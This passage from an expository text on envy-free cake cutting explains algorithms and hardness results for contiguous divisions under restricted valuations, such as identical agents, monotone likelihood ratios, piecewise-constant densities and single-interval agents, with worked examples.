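| At most εn − 1 different valuations | Envy of at most ε | Any |
| Density ratios rise from left to right | As close to exact as desired | Any |
| Listed piecewise-constant densities | Exact | Any fixed number |
| Each agent wants one interval, and none lies inside another | Exact | Any |
| Each agent wants one interval | Envy of at most 1/4 | Any |

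### Agents with the same tastes

If all n agents have the same additive valuation, n−1 cut queries to one of them give pieces that everyone values equally. (Without monotonicity, even three identical agents are a hard case.)

The answer is exact even when the cuts are irrational. For example, if two agents both have density x + 1/2, the only envy-free cut c satisfies $c^2 + c = 1$, so c is about 0.618. In the query model, an agent replies with this exact number, but a computer that stores numbers as fractions has to round it.

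Barman and Kulkarni extend the idea to groups with a few different valuations. Each agent marks the cake into intervals worth ε to it, and the referee cuts at every mark. Agents with the same valuation make the same marks, so if there are at most εn − 1 valuations, there are at most n pieces. The agents then take turns choosing a piece. No piece is worth more than ε to any agent, so no agent's envy exceeds ε.

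With 1,000 agents and an ε of 0.01, the method allows nine different valuations. Each contributes 99 marks, and together the marks create at most 892 cells, so at least 108 agents get nothing. The guarantee is also weak, because ε is ten times a proportional share, which is 0.001. Even with a single valuation, the condition requires ε to be at least 2/n, twice a proportional share.

Requiring that every agent receive something it values would make the problem as hard as the general one. Barman and Kulkarni show this by attaching an extra stretch of cake to an arbitrary instance and adding many identical agents who value only that stretch. The enlarged group has few distinct valuations relative to its size. Under this requirement, the added agents have to share the extra stretch and leave the original cake to the original agents. A fast method for such instances would therefore also give a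 fast method for the general problem, which is PPAD-complete.

### Agents who line up from left to right

Agents can all have different valuations and still be easy to satisfy if their tastes shift steadily along the cake. Barman and Rathi (2020), in *Fair Cake Division Under Monotone Likelihood Ratios*, study agents with positive densities who can be numbered so that, whenever agent j comes after agent i, the ratio

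$$\frac{f_j(x)}{f_i(x)}$$

never falls as x increases. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property.

Agents A and B from the earlier examples have this property. A's density is 1 everywhere, and B's is 3/2 on the left half and 1/2 on the right. The ratio of A's density to B's rises from 2/3 on the left half to 2 on the right, so B comes before A. Agent C, B's mirror image, comes after both. The referee can find this order with one value query per agent, asking each what the right half is worth. The answers are 1/4 for B, 1/2 for A and 3/4 for C.

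Let I be an interval to the left of another interval J, and let r be the density ratio at a point between them. Agent j's density is at most r times agent i's throughout I and at least r times agent i's throughout J. Integrating and dividing gives

$$\frac{v_i(J)}{v_i(I)} \le \frac{v_j(J)}{v_j(I)}.$$

So the later agent always has the stronger relative preference for the piece on the right.

This determines who gets which piece. Suppose an envy-free division gives the left piece I to the later agent j and the right piece J to the earlier agent i. Then j likes I at least as much as J, and i likes J at least as much as I. By the inequality, this is possible only if both agents value the two pieces equally, and then they can swap without loss. For example, when A and B share a cake, A accepts the left piece only if the cut is at 1/2 or further right, and B accepts the right piece only if the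 cut is at 1/3 or further left. No cut satisfies both, so B must have the left piece.

Once the order is known, the referee needs to compare only neighbouring pieces. Barman and Rathi look for what they call a ripple division, in which the first agent values the first two pieces equally, the second agent values the second and third equally, and so on. If agent k values pieces k and k+1 equally, the inequality implies that every later agent values piece k+1 at least as much as piece k, and every earlier agent values it no more than piece k. From left to right, each agent's values therefore never fall up to its own piece and never rise after it, so no agent envies another.

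A ripple division depends on a single number, the position of the first cut. For B, A and C, the referee picks a first cut, asks B where a second piece of equal value would end, and asks A where a third piece worth as much as the second would end:

| First cut | Second cut, from B | End of third piece, from A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | beyond the cake |
| 0.275 | 0.65 | beyond the cake |
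| 0.2625 | 0.575 | 0.8875 |

Halving the range in this way leads to cuts at 3/11 and 7/11, where the third piece ends exactly at 1. If the referee stops early, C takes the small strip left at the right end, which causes very little envy. C answers no questions after the first one about the right half.

The search takes on the order of $n^2\log(\lambda/\varepsilon)$ queries, where λ limits how fast the agents' answers can change. It is therefore efficient even for seven or more agents, for whom no protocol is efficient without restrictions on valuations. Stromquist's three agents cannot be ordered in the way the search requires, because the ratio of C's value to A's falls and then rises from left to right. At the correct cuts, the ratio is 1 for the first piece, below 1 for the second and above 1 for the third.

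For the trio that caused endless adjustments at the start, ordering the agents as B, B's twin, then A gives an exact division in two queries. Since the first two agents are identical, the ripple cuts are at 2/9 and 4/9, which divide the whole into three pieces of equal value to B. B and the twin take the first two pieces, and A takes the last, which is worth 5/9 to A.

Several familiar families of densities line up. With straight-line densities, the agents' order is the order of their slopes. Another example is people along a road who each have a favourite spot, with interest falling off in a bell curve of the same width for everyone. If their favourite spots are $\mu_i < \mu_j$ and the width is σ, the ratio is a constant times

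$$\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_j-\mu_i)\,x}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which rises with x. These people get plots in the order of their favourite spots.

Barman and Rathi also prove that every contiguous envy-free division among such agents is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other division makes one agent better off without making another worse off. This holds even when compared with divisions that give agents several pieces each.

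### Densities that the referee can read in full

The next restriction places no limit on how much agents' valuations differ, but requires each agent to report its complete density. A piecewise-constant density changes at only finitely many breakpoints, so an agent can report it by listing the breakpoints and the density between them. *Envy-Free Mechanisms with Minimum Number of Cuts* (Alijani, Farhadi and colleagues, 2017) gave the exact algorithm for a fixed number of agents mentioned in the last section.

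The referee can find an exact division from such lists by merging all the agents' breakpoints, which divides the cake into cells where every density is constant. The referee then tries every assignment of the n−1 cuts to cells and every order of the agents. While each cut stays within its cell, the value of a piece changes linearly as the cuts move, so the no-envy conditions form a linear program. At least one of these programs has a solution because an envy-free division exists.

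For A, B and C, the only breakpoint is at 1/2. The two cuts can both be in the left half, both in the right half, or one in each, and there are six orders, which makes 18 linear programs. With a cut x in the left half, a cut y in the right half and the order B, A, C, four conditions matter:

$$6x \ge 1+y, \quad y \ge 2x, \quad 2y \ge 1+x, \quad 6y \le 4+x.$$

The first inequality keeps B from envying A, the next two keep A from envying B and C, and the last keeps C from envying A. Their solutions form the four-sided region of envy-free cuts described in the first section, and any corner is an exact answer. If the lists contain only fractions, the corners' coordinates are also fractions, and a computer can write them down exactly.

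The number of linear programs grows quickly. Seven agents with ten breakpoints each can create 71 cells, about 219 million ways to place the six cuts, and about a trillion programs in all. With quasi-linear rents, any assignment that maximizes total value works, but here the referee cannot tell in advance which order is right. If n is not fixed, the method takes exponential time, and the problem is PPAD-complete even for two-valued densities.

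For up to five agents, there is a shortcut. Goldberg and colleagues prove that a close enough approximation already identifies suitable cells and a suitable order, so that one linear program removes the remaining envy. Suppose every numerator and denominator in the lists is at most M, where M is at least 3, and each density has at most k blocks. Then an ε of

$$M^{-20kn}$$

is small enough. This number is minute, but writing it down takes only a moderate number of digits, and the efficient methods for up to five agents can reach it in polynomial time.

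### Why a full description escapes Stromquist's theorem

Stromquist's adversary moves the correct cut away from 1/3 by giving B and C new breakpoints nearby. It can't do this if the agents have already listed all their breakpoints.

A referee who knows only that the densities are piecewise constant can find an exact envy-free division by guessing the breakpoints. The referee asks the agents for values on a grid, guesses the simplest breakpoints that fit the answers, and calculates an envy-free division for the guessed densities. Each agent then values the resulting pieces. If anyone is envious, the referee repeats the procedure on a finer grid. Once the grid separates all the true breakpoints, the referee knows the density on either side of each one and can calculate its exact position from the agents' values. The guess is then correct, so the procedure stops.

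This protocol is finite but not bounded. The adversary can prolong the search to any finite length, because its valuations can be piecewise constant at every stage. Prolonging the search forever would require infinitely many breakpoints clustered around the two correct cuts, which the restriction forbids. A list therefore saves the referee a search of unpredictable length.

If the referee knows that no density has more than k breakpoints, about 2k/ε cut queries per agent are enough to describe the densities approximately, as *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting* (2017) shows. Any method that needs full descriptions can then be turned into an approximate query protocol. For three agents with up to ten breakpoints each and an ε of 0.01, this takes 6,000 queries, while brute force takes about 2,400. The main benefit of full descriptions for envy-freeness is therefore that they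 allow an exact division.

In some families of valuations, a few numbers determine the whole density. For example, a linear density on [0, 1] that integrates to 1 is determined by its slope, which equals 8(v − 1/2), where v is the value of the right half. The referee can therefore learn each agent's density with one query and compute the division without further queries.

### Single peaks and single intervals

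A single-peaked density rises to an agent's favourite point and falls after it. Wang and Wu (2019), in *Cake Cutting with Single-Peaked Valuations*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm for agents whose densities fall linearly on both sides of the peak. The pieces it produces are not contiguous, as Barman and Rathi point out. Bhardwaj, Kumar and Ortega (2020), in *Fairness and Efficiency in Cake-Cutting with Single-Peaked Preferences*, add that the algorithm can waste much of the cake's value and propose simple alternatives that leave nobody worse off.

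If agents accept several intervals each, the referee can cut the cake at every peak and divide each stretch separately. All the densities are linear on each stretch, so the agents can be ordered and a ripple division is envy-free. But each agent then receives a piece of every stretch, and the agents' order may differ between stretches.

A contiguous ripple division is possible if all the densities are shifted copies of the same peak, but may not be if some peaks are sharper than others. For example, if two agents share a favourite point but one has a sharper peak there, the ratio of that agent's density to the other's rises up to the point and falls beyond it, so the ratio doesn't determine which agent should be on the left.

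The same difficulty arises when each agent wants a single interval and values all parts of it equally, like someone who can use a machine only between a release time and a deadline. If no agent's interval lies strictly inside another's, the agents can be ordered from left to right. In this case, Alijani and colleagues efficiently find an exact contiguous envy-free division. Barman and Rathi find an approximate one by giving each agent a tiny density outside its interval, chosen so that the ratios rise.

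When one interval lies inside another, the agents no longer have a clear left-to-right order. Goldberg and colleagues then guarantee envy of at most 1/4 by letting agents choose in order of interval length, shortest first. Each agent tries to take a piece that it values at 1/4 and that includes the midpoint of its interval. An agent who succeeds has envy of at most 1/4, for the same reason as in Barman and Kulkarni's method. An agent whose midpoint is already taken also stays within this bound, because earlier agents have shorter intervals and their chosen pieces are therefore worth at most 1/4 to it. The algorithm then extends the pieces to cover the rest of the cake without raising anyone's envy above 1/4. Barman and Kulkarni's later method achieves almost the same bound for all additive agents, so this restriction now gains very little.

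### Fixing the order or a cut in advance

Even with simple valuations, an envy-free division may not exist if the division must also meet an outside constraint. A senior user may be entitled to the first slot on a machine, or a road may cross a piece of land so that no plot can include both sides. For example, A and B have no envy-free division in which A gets the left piece.

Goldberg and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a contiguous envy-free division exists if the division must also follow a fixed order of the agents, give a particular agent the leftmost piece, or include a cut at a particular position. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give fast algorithms for many puzzles and scheduling problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The result holds even if each agent values all the parts it likes at the same density, and even if the division may leave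 envy of up to 0.01.

The proof starts from logical formulas in which each clause has three literals, each a variable or its negation. The task is to make at least one literal in every clause true. Goldberg and colleagues represent each clause by three agents, one for each literal, and a stretch of cake with nine blocks. The blocks are assigned to the agents in rotation, and each is worth 0.24 to its agent. Two cuts divide this stretch among the three agents. To get more than 0.24, an agent needs parts of two of its own blocks and everything in between. Three such pieces would take up twelve blocks, so at least one agent gets 0.24 or less.

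Each agent's remaining value, 0.28, is in one block on a separate stretch for its variable. An agent whose own piece is worth at most 0.24 to it would envy anyone who got that block whole, so a cut must pass through the block. But only one cut falls on each variable's stretch, and the blocks for the variable and its negation lie in different places. No two of these agents therefore represent a variable and its negation, so all their literals can be made true together, which satisfies every clause.

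The constraint ensures that each stretch gets the right number of cuts. Suppose one agent must take the leftmost piece, which is worth at most 1/7 to it. The agent has three blocks further along, each worth 2/7, so all three must be cut. Those cuts leave a second agent with a small piece, which forces cuts through that agent's other blocks, and so on along the cake. This leaves only two cuts for each clause and one for each variable.

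These results apply only when the number of agents can grow. For a fixed number of agents with listed piecewise-constant densities, fixing the order only reduces the number of linear programs to try, and fixing a cut only adds an equation to each. The problem is also easy for any number of agents if the constraint fixes all n−1 cuts, because the pieces are then known and the referee only has to match each agent with one of its favourite pieces.

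For indivisible items in a row, a contiguous envy-free division may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard even without an outside constraint. Goldberg and colleagues prove this for agents who each value the same number of items at 1 and all other items at 0. The problem remains NP-hard if envy is allowed up to any fixed fraction, below 1/13, of an agent's total value.
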